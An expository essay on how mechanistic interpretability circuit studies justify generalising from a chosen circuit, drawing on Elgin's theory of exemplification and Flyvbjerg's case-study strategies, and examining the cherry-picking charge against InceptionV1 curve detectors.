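# How interpretability studies justify treating a chosen circuit as representative of a model's behaviour

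## What a circuit study is and what it claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as the text it produces, because many different procedures can yield the same answers and correct outputs alone do not show which one the network uses (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). In a circuit study, a common method in this field, a researcher picks one narrow task that a network performs, such as choosing "is" over "are" after a singular noun, and looks for the small set of internal parts that performs it. Those parts and the connections between them form a circuit. Researchers first described circuits in image-recognition networks, and most now work on language models.

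Researchers study chosen cases because nobody can yet give a full account of a large model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) began with language models of at most two layers and left out one of the two usual types of component, although the language model GPT-3 already had 96 layers. Size is still an obstacle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that one preparatory step takes thousands of hours of specialised chip time for a model with 9 billion parameters, and calls the same step intractable for the largest models.

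A circuit study examines one case, but its conclusion usually extends beyond that case. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's standing problems. They say that papers often report carefully selected examples, or capabilities on which a method happens to do well, and may leave out the failures. The justification for generalising from a chosen circuit to the model's behaviour depends partly on the conditions for using examples in general, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin has set out. It also depends on what a circuit study measures and which of several quite different conclusions the researcher draws.

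### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each input token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

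Two types of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's; a head might carry the fact that "book" is singular forward to the place where the verb is due. An MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what has accumulated there. If h(n) stands for the residual stream after layer n, then, leaving out some rescaling,

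h(n) = h(n − 1) + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

Because each layer only adds, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything that earlier components have contributed. A component in layer 2 can therefore affect one in layer 9 directly. This lets researchers draw the model as a graph in which each head and each MLP is a node, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that can take in its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP in each, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's graph, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) gives less than 5% of a model's edges as a common size.

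Researchers can also treat every neuron inside an MLP as a node, which gives far more nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

### The steps of a study

A circuit study starts by naming a behaviour and checking that the model performs it well. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the model mostly fails, there may be no settled mechanism to find. This requirement is sensible, but it limits which behaviours can be studied. In tests for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2 small scored 92% on completing a sentence with the right name and 6% on multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, so a circuit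 study of that model can take up the first task but not the second. Most methods also explain the choice of a single token. Even before anyone looks inside the network, the selection therefore favours behaviours that a model performs well and completes in a single token.

Next the researcher builds a task dataset, usually by filling the blanks in a sentence template, and pairs each prompt with one that differs in the respect under study. For subject-verb agreement, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives the pair "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". The first is the clean prompt, which calls for a singular verb, and the second is the corrupted prompt, which calls for a plural one. The researcher also needs a measure of success, most often the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong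 one.

The partner prompt, a corrupted version of the original, helps define the task being studied. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right ending is "Mary". If the corrupted version swaps in a random name, the study is about preferring "Mary" to a random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary".

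The next step is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output, or activation, of every component. In a second run, on the clean prompt, the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one and lets everything downstream recompute. If the lead of "is" over "are" shrinks, that component's activation depended on whether the text had "book" or "books". A head that behaves identically on both prompts, such as one that registers that a verb is due, will look unimportant because patching it changes nothing. Patching in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether a component can restore the right answer by itself. Researchers can also patch a single edge, so that the replaced activation reaches only one later component.

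Patching is one way to ablate a component, which means removing its contribution. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but that value may never have occurred in training, so performance may drop because later layers receive unusual input. Using an average over many prompts is safer but can still mislead. Rai, Zhou and colleagues describe a component whose activations all lie on a circle, so their average is at the centre, where no real activation falls. Patching in a value from another prompt avoids this problem.

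Patching every edge in turn takes a separate run for each, which is too slow for large models. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together. Edge attribution patching, the simplest of them, gives an edge e the score

score(e) ≈ (rate at which m changes with e's activation) × (clean activation − corrupted activation),

where m is the measure of success. It needs two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The price is a straight-line approximation, which can miss effects that bend or that appear only when several edges change together. The researcher averages each edge's score over the dataset and keeps the edges with the largest ones.

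Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, observe that averaging over prompts treats them all as instances of the same computation, and that the procedure returns one circuit whether or not they are. The circuit also depends heavily on the scoring method. Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same tasks and measured overlap as the share of components in either circuit that appear in both. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

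### Faithfulness

To check the circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The usual score is faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m(G) is the average logit difference of the full model on the dataset, m(C) is the same quantity when only the circuit C is left intact, and m(∅) is the same quantity when every component in the graph is ablated. Suppose the average logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 2.9 for the circuit. The full model scores 3.0 above the ablated one and the circuit scores 2.4 above it, so faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. This just meets the target of at least 80% that Rai, Geva and Yao describe as typical.

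The score has no lower or upper limit. Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. In the example, m(C) = 4.1 would give a faithfulness of 1.2. A circuit can also do worse than the fully ablated model, and m(C) = −0.1 would give −0.2. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), the circuits for two kinds of misleading sentence in a small model scored 0.20 and 3.48. The best value is 1, so 3.48 is a poor result. When Rai, Geva and Yao ran an arithmetic circuit on a task about which object is in which box, it scored −0.17. The ratio is also unstable when the full model barely outperforms the ablated one, because the denominator is then close to zero.

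Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. The companion test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, to see whether the behaviour breaks. *Query Circuits* (2025) treats this as a test of necessity, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls a similar measure completeness, with 0 as the ideal. A circuit could pass both tests without being the only candidate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term circuit non-uniqueness for cases where two different circuits are both faithful on one dataset. The score also depends on the kind of ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit evaluation, cites a finding that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

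The remaining step is interpretation, in which the researcher says what each part does. Someone might notice that a head lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, guess that it prevents repetition, and ablate it to see whether repetition returns. An interpretation needs its own evidence, because a faithfulness of 0.8 shows only that these components and edges reproduce most of the behaviour, not how they do it.

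### Five claims that one circuit may have to support

If the agreement study goes well, someone might write "this is how the model makes verbs agree". That sentence could mean at least five things, and evidence for each one does not establish the next.

The narrowest claim in a circuit study is that certain components led the model to prefer "is" after a single prompt, such as "The book on the table". Patching can support this quite directly. But some of these components may respond only to the word "book" rather than to singular nouns in general, and testing one prompt cannot distinguish these possibilities.

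Supporting a claim about the task dataset requires testing the circuit on many nouns. If the circuit is faithful over a thousand prompts of the form "The [noun] on the table", a book-specific head cannot explain the result. But the faithfulness score is an average, so 0.8 could also mean that half the prompts score 1.0 and half score 0.6, provided that the full model does equally well on both halves. How much the circuits for individual prompts overlap also depends on how finely the model is divided into nodes. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each prompt separately and counted the components that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts. With one of their scoring methods, these components made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLPs, and 3.9% when they were neurons.

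Suppose the circuit holds up on all thousand prompts, and the subject is the second word in every one. The dataset then can't distinguish a head that finds the grammatical subject from one that always takes its information from the second word. The model may also use other heads to get "Beside the lamps, the book" right, and the original circuit wouldn't explain that success. Testing the claim about agreement in any wording therefore requires prompts from other templates. This matters in practice because Wu and colleagues found that different templates for the same task activate different circuits.

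Even if a circuit accounted for agreement in every wording, that would be evidence only about agreement. Choosing between "it" and "them" for a noun earlier in the text also depends on number, but the model might use the same components for this task or separate ones. One can test this by measuring the unchanged agreement circuit's faithfulness on the pronoun task, which *CircuitKIT* scores separately from robustness to paraphrase. Overlap between the two tasks' circuits would be only weak evidence of reuse. Li and Subramani compared the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with that of ablating the circuits of other tasks, many of them unrelated. At the level of heads and MLPs, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more under one scoring method, and 5.4 under the other. Much of what such circuits contain seems to be general components that nearly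 any task needs.

The widest claim extends a circuit study's findings to other models. The hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks is called universality. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear idea of what a representative sample of language models would be, and so no settled grounds for generalizing from the model studied to others. It is also unclear what would count as finding the same circuit in a second model. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in layer 3 of one model need not correspond to head 5 in layer 3 of another. Trott suggests comparing what components do, where they sit, when in training they form, how they connect to one another and which region of weight space they occupy.

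Trott tracked heads that attend to the preceding token through the training of four sizes of the Pythia model family, with nine random starting points for each size. These heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in almost every run, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. If the agreement circuit behaved likewise, the claim that other models have it too would hold for what its heads do and when they appear, but it would be an unreliable guide to where they are.

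## Elgin's account of what makes an example telling

In each of those five claims, a few cases stand for a larger class. People use examples this way outside AI research too. A tailor's customer judges a roll of cloth from a scrap, and a mining inspector judges the air in a mine from one container of it. In *Making Manifest*, Elgin (2011) explains how such examples work and when they justify a conclusion about something beyond themselves.

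### Having a property and referring to it

Exemplification is Elgin's name for the relation between an example and what it is an example of. It has two conditions. First, the example must have the property it exemplifies, so a swatch of herringbone tweed can exemplify herringbone but a swatch of seersucker cannot. Second, the example must refer to that property, which in practice means that someone uses it to draw attention to the property. Anything that meets both conditions is an exemplar. The tweed swatch is also square and frayed at the edges, but it doesn't exemplify those properties because it isn't used to draw attention to them. The word "herringbone" isn't an exemplar of the pattern either, because it refers to the pattern without having it, so nobody can learn from the word alone what the pattern looks like.

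Exemplification is therefore selective, and an exemplar need not exemplify its most obvious property. The most obvious property of a manufacturing process may be its noise, but a safety inspector treats the process as an example of vulnerability to sabotage, which is barely detectable. Since an exemplar has countless properties and exemplifies only a few, someone has to interpret it, which involves deciding which dimension matters (for fabric, pattern, weight or colour) and how specific the property is. The same swatch can exemplify herringbone as opposed to houndstooth, or tightly packed herringbone as opposed to a looser kind.

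Circuits raise the same problem of specificity. In the agreement study, a head that carries the grammatical number of "book" forward to the verb is an example of a head that moves information about number, and also of a head that moves information of any kind. Both descriptions are correct, but many more heads fit the second.

By exemplifying a property, an exemplar also refers indirectly to everything else that has it. Elgin says that it "typifies" this wider set, the target class, when all of its members, and nothing else, have the property. This definition can be satisfied trivially, as her example of an opinion poll shows. A pollster who says that the poll represents everyone who shares the opinions voiced in it makes a claim that is certain to be true but uninformative, whereas the claim that it represents likely voters is informative and might be false. Similarly, a circuit researcher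 can safely say that the circuit accounts for every prompt on which it is faithful. To say anything useful about the model, the researcher has to describe the class without mentioning faithfulness, for instance as "sentences whose subject is a singular or plural noun", and that description could turn out to be wrong.

### Telling and typical cases

Elgin calls an instance telling when it exemplifies a property it has. She uses paint companies' colour cards as an illustration in *Ejemplos elocuentes* (Elgin, 2012), the Spanish translation of her essay "Telling Instances". A card is a telling instance of its colour, but a mere instance of its size, its age and its distance from the Eiffel Tower. Other things of the same colour may be useless as samples. For example, the roof of a crocodile's mouth is a distinctive yellowish pink, but customers could not safely look at it.

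A telling instance does not have to be a good specimen of its kind, either. Kulvicki points out in *Metaphorical exemplification and expression* that Nelson Goodman, from whom Elgin took the notion of exemplification, never required this. A crushed Toyota Corolla could still serve as a sample Corolla under the right circumstances.

Typical cases are often hard to learn from. A scientist who wants to study how water conducts electricity distils it first, because with rainwater nobody could tell whether the water or the impurities carried the current. Distilled water is less typical than rainwater, but it is a better example for this purpose.

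Elgin's fullest illustration is an experiment on bisphenol-A, a chemical used in plastics. To find out whether it causes cancer, investigators put genetically identical mice in otherwise identical environments and give half of them massive doses. Wild mice vary genetically and face predators, and no animal outside a laboratory would take in nearly so much of the chemical. Elgin argues that these unnatural conditions allow the experiment to reveal something about nature.

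They do so in different ways, however. The genetic uniformity rules out a rival explanation. If more of the exposed mice develop cancer, their genes cannot be the reason, because the unexposed mice have the same ones. The massive dose is meant to produce an effect big enough to see in a small animal over a short time, but the investigators have to assume that this effect reflects what smaller amounts do to larger animals over longer periods. Using mice instead of people does not rule out any rival explanation, and is acceptable only if mice resemble other mammals in the respects that matter. If the assumption about doses were false, the experiment could still show that massive doses cause cancer in mice, but it would no longer support a conclusion about people who drink from plastic bottles.

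An untypical case can therefore be telling when its oddity removes a source of confusion, provided there is separate reason to expect the same property in ordinary cases. "The book on the table" and "The books on the table" are odd inputs for a language model, but because they differ in only one respect, a change in its output has one likely cause. A newspaper article would be more typical but much less useful, since patching in activations from a different article would change the number of the subject along with almost everything else. Researchers who train a small network only on modular addition narrow the case even further. Narrowing makes the results clearer each time, but the researcher still has to show that the model handles newspaper articles in the same way.

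In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) makes the stronger claim that too much detail can hide a pattern. One of her examples is a model of a dripping tap that treats the stream as a vertical line and ignores gravity. The model explains why different liquids have the same shape when a drop breaks off. A calculation that included every detail of one liquid and one tap would not show that gravity is irrelevant to this shape, or that other liquids share it. Biologists similarly treat a population as infinite to remove the effects of chance on which genes spread, so that the other influences stand out.

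Elgin also discusses a more modest position, which she attributes to the philosopher Michael Strevens, that an inaccuracy is harmless if it makes no difference to the outcome. This is useful for circuits because researchers can often check it. If a study left out introductory phrases, they can add one, as in "Beside the lamps, the book", and see whether the circuit is still faithful.

### Where the justification comes from

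Suppose the mining inspector measures 0.002% carbon monoxide in a sample. Inferring that the rest of the mine has the same proportion relies on how the inspector took the sample and on assumptions about how air mixes underground. Elgin asks whether the sample is characteristic of the whole mine or only of the air at a certain depth. Further analysis of the same sample would not answer this. In her account, an exemplar gives fairly direct access to the property it exemplifies, but access to the wider class is only as good as the background assumptions, which are fallible.

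Background assumptions can also change after an experiment is over. Elgin imagines that the exposed mice became obese more often than the others, but that nobody at the time had reason to think this mattered, so the obese mice did not exemplify obesity. If later research linked obesity to cancer, scientists might reinterpret the old experiment to include the weight gain in its findings. This seems legitimate, but the evidence would be weaker than if the investigators had set out to study weight, because with enough measurements, some difference between the two groups is likely to turn up by chance.

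That is one reason why it matters when the interpretation is settled. Elgin remarks that in science people typically recognise in advance what range of things an exemplar can show. In the mouse experiment, let d be the gap in cancer incidence between exposed and unexposed mice. Before they begin, the investigators use statistics to fix a threshold n and a margin Δ, and they read the result as follows:

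- d of at least n is evidence that the chemical causes cancer;
- d below n − Δ is evidence that it does not;
- anything in between is a null result.

With n at 10 percentage points and Δ at 6, a gap of 12 points would support the hypothesis, a gap of 3 would count against it, and a gap of 7 would be inconclusive. Scientists also limit precision in advance, so if the exact proportion of carbon monoxide were 0.002154%, the sample would exemplify only 0.002%. Elgin adds that if scientists never agree on what an experiment exemplifies, this is strong evidence that it is flawed.

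Circuit research has some agreement of this kind. Researchers can adopt the usual target of 80% faithfulness before looking at their results. But that target measures whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour on the task dataset. There is no similar convention for how much rewording a circuit should survive, or in how many models it should appear, before someone may call it the model's way of making verbs agree.

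### Four questions for a circuit study

Elgin writes about art and science in general and does not apply her account to circuits. The closest published application appears to be by the philosopher Sara Mann, who uses the account to assess the pictures that researchers offer as explanations of image classifiers, networks that sort images into categories. Mann distinguishes samples from exemplars, and so uses "exemplar" more narrowly than Elgin does. A photograph of an unusual-looking bird surrounded by other species is a sample in Mann's sense, because a beginner cannot tell what in it matters. A field guide's drawing, which shows a typical bird and emphasises its distinguishing marks, is an exemplar. The difference is one of degree and depends on how much work has gone into preventing a misreading. Mann also wants an exemplar to have a clear scope. A circuit diagram with every head labelled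 could be easy to read and still lack one, if the researchers did not state which prompts and models it covered.

For a circuit study, Elgin's account leads to four questions:

1. Which property do the researchers want the circuit to show?
2. Does the circuit have that property?
3. What is the target class, and why believe that the property extends to it?
4. How did the researchers choose the case, and what did they set aside?

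The circuit alone does not always make clear which property it exemplifies. Researchers could present the agreement circuit to show how one model makes verbs agree, that a grammatical skill can depend on a handful of heads, or that activation patching works. One clear success is enough to show that patching can find a circuit, but it is only limited evidence of how the model handles agreement.

Ablation and patching can test whether the circuit has the property, but the test has to fit the description of that property. For instance, high faithfulness on a single template does not establish that the circuit identifies the grammatical subject.

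To extend the property to a target class, researchers need either results from outside the original dataset or an argument that the differences between the dataset and the target class do not matter. They might argue, for example, that a certain head attends to the subject wherever it appears in the sentence. They can check this on sentences with varied structures before rerunning the full faithfulness test.

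The material that researchers set aside includes prompts the model got wrong, components they left out of the graph, and whole behaviours they examined and dropped. If a team examined twenty behaviours and published only the one with a tidy circuit, that circuit may be real, but it would be poor evidence that behaviours generally have tidy circuits. A reader who did not know about the other nineteen could not tell. Critics who have accused the study of curve detectors in image networks of cherry-picking were objecting to this kind of omission.

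An example can be useful even when questions about its target class have no good answer. Briesen (2021), in *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding*, accepts that exemplars can draw attention to overlooked features and suggest hypotheses worth testing, while rejecting part of Elgin's wider theory, including her argument that objects such as artworks can be part of someone's understanding. Briesen also argues that philosophers with quite different theories of knowledge can accept this role for exemplars. On this view, a circuit from a single template at least gives researchers something specific to look for when they study the next template.

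### What different ways of choosing a case can license

Social scientists have long argued about whether it is possible to generalise from one case. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, replies that it depends on the case and how the researcher chose it. He distinguishes random selection from several ways of choosing a case for the information it is likely to provide. The table applies five of these strategies to the agreement study.

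| Strategy | How it might work for verb agreement | What the result can license |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw sentences at random from a large body of text | An estimate of how often the circuit works on text of that kind |
| Extreme | Take the longest gap between subject and verb that the model can handle | A conclusion about what is possible, with no indication of how common it is |
| Maximum variation | Take a few templates that differ as much as possible in word order | A conclusion about whether word order matters |
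| Critical | Take the wording on which the hypothesis is most likely to fail, or least likely to | A conclusion about the wordings in between |
| Paradigmatic | Take a study that can serve as a model for others | Methods and concepts for later work |

A random sample has to be large enough to be good evidence. Suppose that a circuit works on only one sentence in twenty. A single random draw would still succeed 5% of the time, so one success rules out very little. Thirty successes in thirty draws are much stronger evidence, because even a circuit that worked on 90% of sentences would succeed on all thirty only about 4% of the time. The estimate also applies only to the population from which the sentences were drawn. A thousand prompts made by putting random nouns into "The [noun] on the table" are a random sample of that template, and results on them are very little evidence about English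 in general.

A single result from a critical case can support a much broader conclusion. Flyvbjerg's example is the demonstration that finally refuted Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. After the invention of the air pump, people could drop a piece of lead and a feather in a vacuum tube and watch them fall at the same speed. They didn't need a large random sample of objects, because if Galileo's view held for materials this different, they could expect it to hold for most others.

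The logic also works in the other direction. In the 1960s the sociologist John Goldthorpe and colleagues tested the thesis that prosperous workers were losing their working-class identity. They chose Luton, an English industrial town with high wages and social stability, because it was as favourable to the thesis as they could find. Even there they found an independent working-class culture, which made it unlikely that the thesis would hold in less favourable places. The study also shows that a case chosen with a thesis in mind need not confirm it. One of the five misunderstandings about case studies that Flyvbjerg lists is that they are biased towards confirming what the researcher already thinks.

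The conclusion a critical case supports depends on its result. If the Luton researchers had found that class identity was disappearing, they would have learned little about poorer towns. Similarly, as the previous section explained, circuit researchers usually start with behaviours that a model performs well and completes in a single token, which are favourable conditions for finding a circuit. Failing to find one there would cast serious doubt on the idea that circuits explain behaviour in general, but finding one would be much weaker evidence about messier tasks. To argue from success, a researcher would want the equivalent of the feather, a prompt on which the circuit was likely to fail.

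However, someone has to know which cases are hard. Physics and everyday experience gave people good reason to regard lead and feathers as extremes among falling objects. Nobody has an equally well-tested ranking of prompts by how likely they are to engage a different circuit, and a sentence that looks complicated to a person may be routine for the model.

Flyvbjerg concludes that a discipline without many thorough case studies is ineffective, because it has no paradigmatic cases to guide further work. But a study can become paradigmatic because its results were unusually clear, and its influence is then no evidence that other circuits will resemble the one it describes.

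### Two objections to the account

Van der Berg (2012), in *Towards defending a semantic theory of expression in art*, describes an objection from Mark Textor and others that Goodman's account of exemplification is circular. Goodman says that an object exemplifies the properties it displays, but he explains displaying a property as exemplifying it. This gives no way to separate the properties an object exemplifies from those it merely has. Textor traces the problem to Goodman's habit of writing as if works of art drew attention to their own properties, when in fact "people do so". If Textor is right, the account needs some repair before we can use it to say which property a circuit exemplifies.

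Textor also supplies the best reply, to let people's intentions decide. When a concertmaster plays an A before a concert, the players have to hear the pitch and also recognise that the concertmaster wants them to attend to it. Where a practice is well established, a convention can serve the same purpose, so nobody has to explain that a swatch shows texture and colour but not size. Elgin's own formulation is already close to this. In a later essay, *Exemplification*, she writes that anything becomes an example simply by being used as one.

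*Five Ways of (not) Defining Exemplification* (Vermeulen, Brun and Baumberger, 2009) offers a different defence, arguing that exemplification is a basic notion in Goodman's theory, undefined but clear enough to use. Perhaps that is enough for a theory of symbols. Textor's amendment is more helpful for circuits, because two readers of a paper may honestly disagree about what a circuit is an example of, and they can settle the matter by checking what the researchers said they were trying to show. The researchers' intentions settle only that question, and cannot give a circuit a property it lacks or extend a property to untested prompts.

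The other objection, which is more worrying in practice, is that if an exemplar shows only what is relevant, and researchers decide what is relevant, they can choose whatever suits them. If an agreement circuit fails on reworded prompts, one researcher could reply that it was only ever an example of agreement in the original wording, and another could dismiss the failures as noise. Elgin's account might seem to allow both responses, since it makes selectivity part of what an example is.

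The best reply is that researchers should choose which features matter before they see the result. Elgin gives the example of an electrocardiogram, the printed trace of a patient's heartbeat. Cardiologists agree beforehand that the shape and frequency of the wave matter, up to a certain precision, and that the colour and thickness of the line do not. A cardiologist who finds an odd-looking wave can ask a colleague, try another machine or order a different test, but cannot then decide that shape is irrelevant. Elgin says that knowing in advance what one is measuring, and how precisely, protects against bias and subjectivity.

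In the mouse experiment, the investigators may set aside genetic variation by choosing identical mice, since this removes a possible cause of cancer without regard to how the experiment will come out. They may not discard the exposed mice that stayed healthy, because that would remove results on the basis of how they came out. Similarly, researchers studying a circuit may decide at the start to use only nouns that the model processes as a single token, but they may not drop the prompts on which the circuit scored badly unless they report it and narrow their claim to match.

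This reply is weaker for circuits than for cardiology, which has settled conventions about what to read from a trace. A circuit researcher can often try several templates, scoring methods and kinds of ablation before deciding which results to present. Without a shared convention, researchers can still state the property and the target class before testing, report how many candidates they examined, and test the circuit on prompts they didn't use to choose it. They can also narrow their claim when a test fails. If the agreement circuit fails on "Beside the lamps, the book", it may still account for agreement in sentences that begin with their subject. But the researchers drew that restriction from the failed prompts, so they need new prompts to test it.

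## The charge of cherry-picking against curve detectors

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a team at OpenAI, argued that researchers could understand a neural network by studying it one neuron at a time. It claimed that networks consist of meaningful features, that the connections between features form circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which is known as the universality hypothesis. The team called these claims speculative and supported them with a handful of examples, mostly from the image classifier InceptionV1, including a family of neurons that respond to curves. Critics later accused the essay of cherry-picking. The curve neurons are a good test of that charge because the same team went on to study them for months.

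### The neurons and the reasons for choosing them

A neuron in InceptionV1 multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The a's are the earlier outputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that the network learned in training. The neuron fires when its output is above zero. The network applies the same neuron at every position in the image, so each output describes one patch. The curve detectors are ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b that fire when the patch contains a curve with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds best to a different orientation. The nodes of their circuit are single neurons and the edges are weights.

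Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) explained in *Curve Detectors* why they chose curves. Researchers widely agreed that neurons near the input detect edges, but many doubted reports of neurons for eyes, heads or cars. Curves are a modest step beyond edges. They are also easy to draw, so researchers can make unlimited test images, and the neurons are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

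Curve detectors resemble Elgin's distilled water, since the team chose them for their clarity and not because they were typical. The team's stated aim was to persuade sceptics that at least curve detectors exist. One sound case is enough for that, but not for the broader claim in *Zoom In* that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks".

### Testing the neurons

*Curve Detectors* distinguishes four things that "this neuron detects curves" can mean: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; it has no significant second function; and the family of neurons as a whole covers every orientation.

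To test the first claim, the team adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The resulting images always showed curves, even when the team also optimized for variety. If the neuron had responded equally to curves and fur, some of the images should have shown fur. But this method finds only the images that excite a neuron most, so it could miss another kind that excites it weakly.

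The team turned to real photographs, concentrating on one neuron, 3b:379. Many of the images that activated it most strongly were clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The team traced which outputs from the previous layer had contributed to each response, and found that the curved parts of the images were responsible. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. Almost all the strong responses were to curves.

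Weak responses tracked curves less closely. The neuron fires strongly so rarely that most of the images labelled as curves excited it weakly or not at all. *Curve Detectors* argues that counting images is the wrong measure, and weights each response by its size. Suppose, for example, that a neuron fires at 50 on 8% of patches and at 500 on 0.2%. The weak responses are 40 times as common, but they contribute only four times as much to the average output (4 against 1). With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the curve detector's output.

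That leaves 45%, which seems a lot for a neuron with only one function. Of all the tests, this one came closest to counting against the claim. "Curve Detectors" attributes the 45% to noisy images and labelling errors, and reports that tracing what had excited the neuron revealed faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. The explanation is plausible, but the tracing relies on the neuron's own weights, so it isn't an independent judgement that a curve was there. A second person's labels would have been better evidence.

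Simple computer-drawn curves gave cleaner results. They excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. The team also drew angles, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. This counts against the rival idea that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation, because a sharp corner should then have worked about as well as an arc. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

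When the team rotated photographs that excited one detector, its response faded and the next detector began to fire, as expected of a family. The family left gaps in the range of orientations, which the team attributed partly to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found further curve detectors in some of these gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned patterns. The original description of the family was incomplete because the team had examined neurons one at a time, and these detectors were not apparent from individual neurons.

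### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

These tests don't explain how the network detects curves, so the team looked at the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each curve detector in mixed3b to each simpler curve detector in the layer before. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one responds to small pieces of curve along an arc. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole pattern rotates from one detector to the next.

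Olah and colleagues admitted that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. A reader might also worry that people who expect to see a curve in a grid of numbers will find one.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) answered that worry in *Curve Circuits* by building the circuit from scratch. They set the weights of an artificial network by hand and compared its curve neurons with the natural ones. The two sets responded in roughly the same way to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, the author who set the weights did so without looking at the original network, and the reconstruction has around 50,000 parameters. It builds lines from edge detectors, early curves from lines, and full curves from both.

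The reconstruction was a demanding test, because if the team had misunderstood an essential step, the artificial neurons would probably have failed to respond to curves or responded to the wrong ones. Its success shows that the proposed method is sufficient to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses nothing else. Shah notes that the rebuilt version lacked the original's robustness to colours and textures, so it was missing some of what the natural circuit does.

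Shah also points out that such a large circuit has a short description because the detectors are rotated copies of one another, as are many of the neurons that feed them. Someone who understands one copy can largely infer the rest. Shah estimates that this symmetry shortens the description about fiftyfold, and wonders whether it is common in networks trained on realistic tasks or specific to vision. If it is specific to vision, that is a reason not to expect the same success with a language model, since symmetry made it possible for the team to rebuild this circuit.

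### Casper's objection

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the charge of cherry-picking in 2023. A large network has so many neurons and weights, some of which do little, that it contains an enormous number of subnetworks someone could study. *Zoom In* picked out a few, presented them as coherent circuits and explained how they worked, without correcting for how many it could have chosen from. Casper thought the account of the curve circuit was a very good hypothesis, but objected to the method of choosing neurons that seem to fit together and then constructing a story about them, because it had produced explanations elsewhere that failed to generalise.

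Casper also argued that the existence of a small circuit for a task is not impressive by itself, because it is easy to find a subnetwork that performs some task. Other researchers had obtained working networks merely by deleting the parameters that didn't help. He further warned that if researchers routinely display their best examples, the field will come to favour methods that do well in the best case, even though safety depends on the average and worst cases.

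The statistical core of the objection is easy to see with some invented numbers. Suppose a researcher looks through 10,000 neurons, and that a neuron with no real function has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking convincingly like a detector of something. Even if none of the neurons has a real function, the expected number of convincing accidents is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

If each of 10,000 neurons independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking like a curve detector by accident, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A paper that showed the best three would look much like a paper about three real detectors. The problem is worse for circuits because there are more possible connections than neurons. Two layers of 500 neurons each have 250,000 pairs between them, so at the same rate about 250 connections would seem meaningful by accident.

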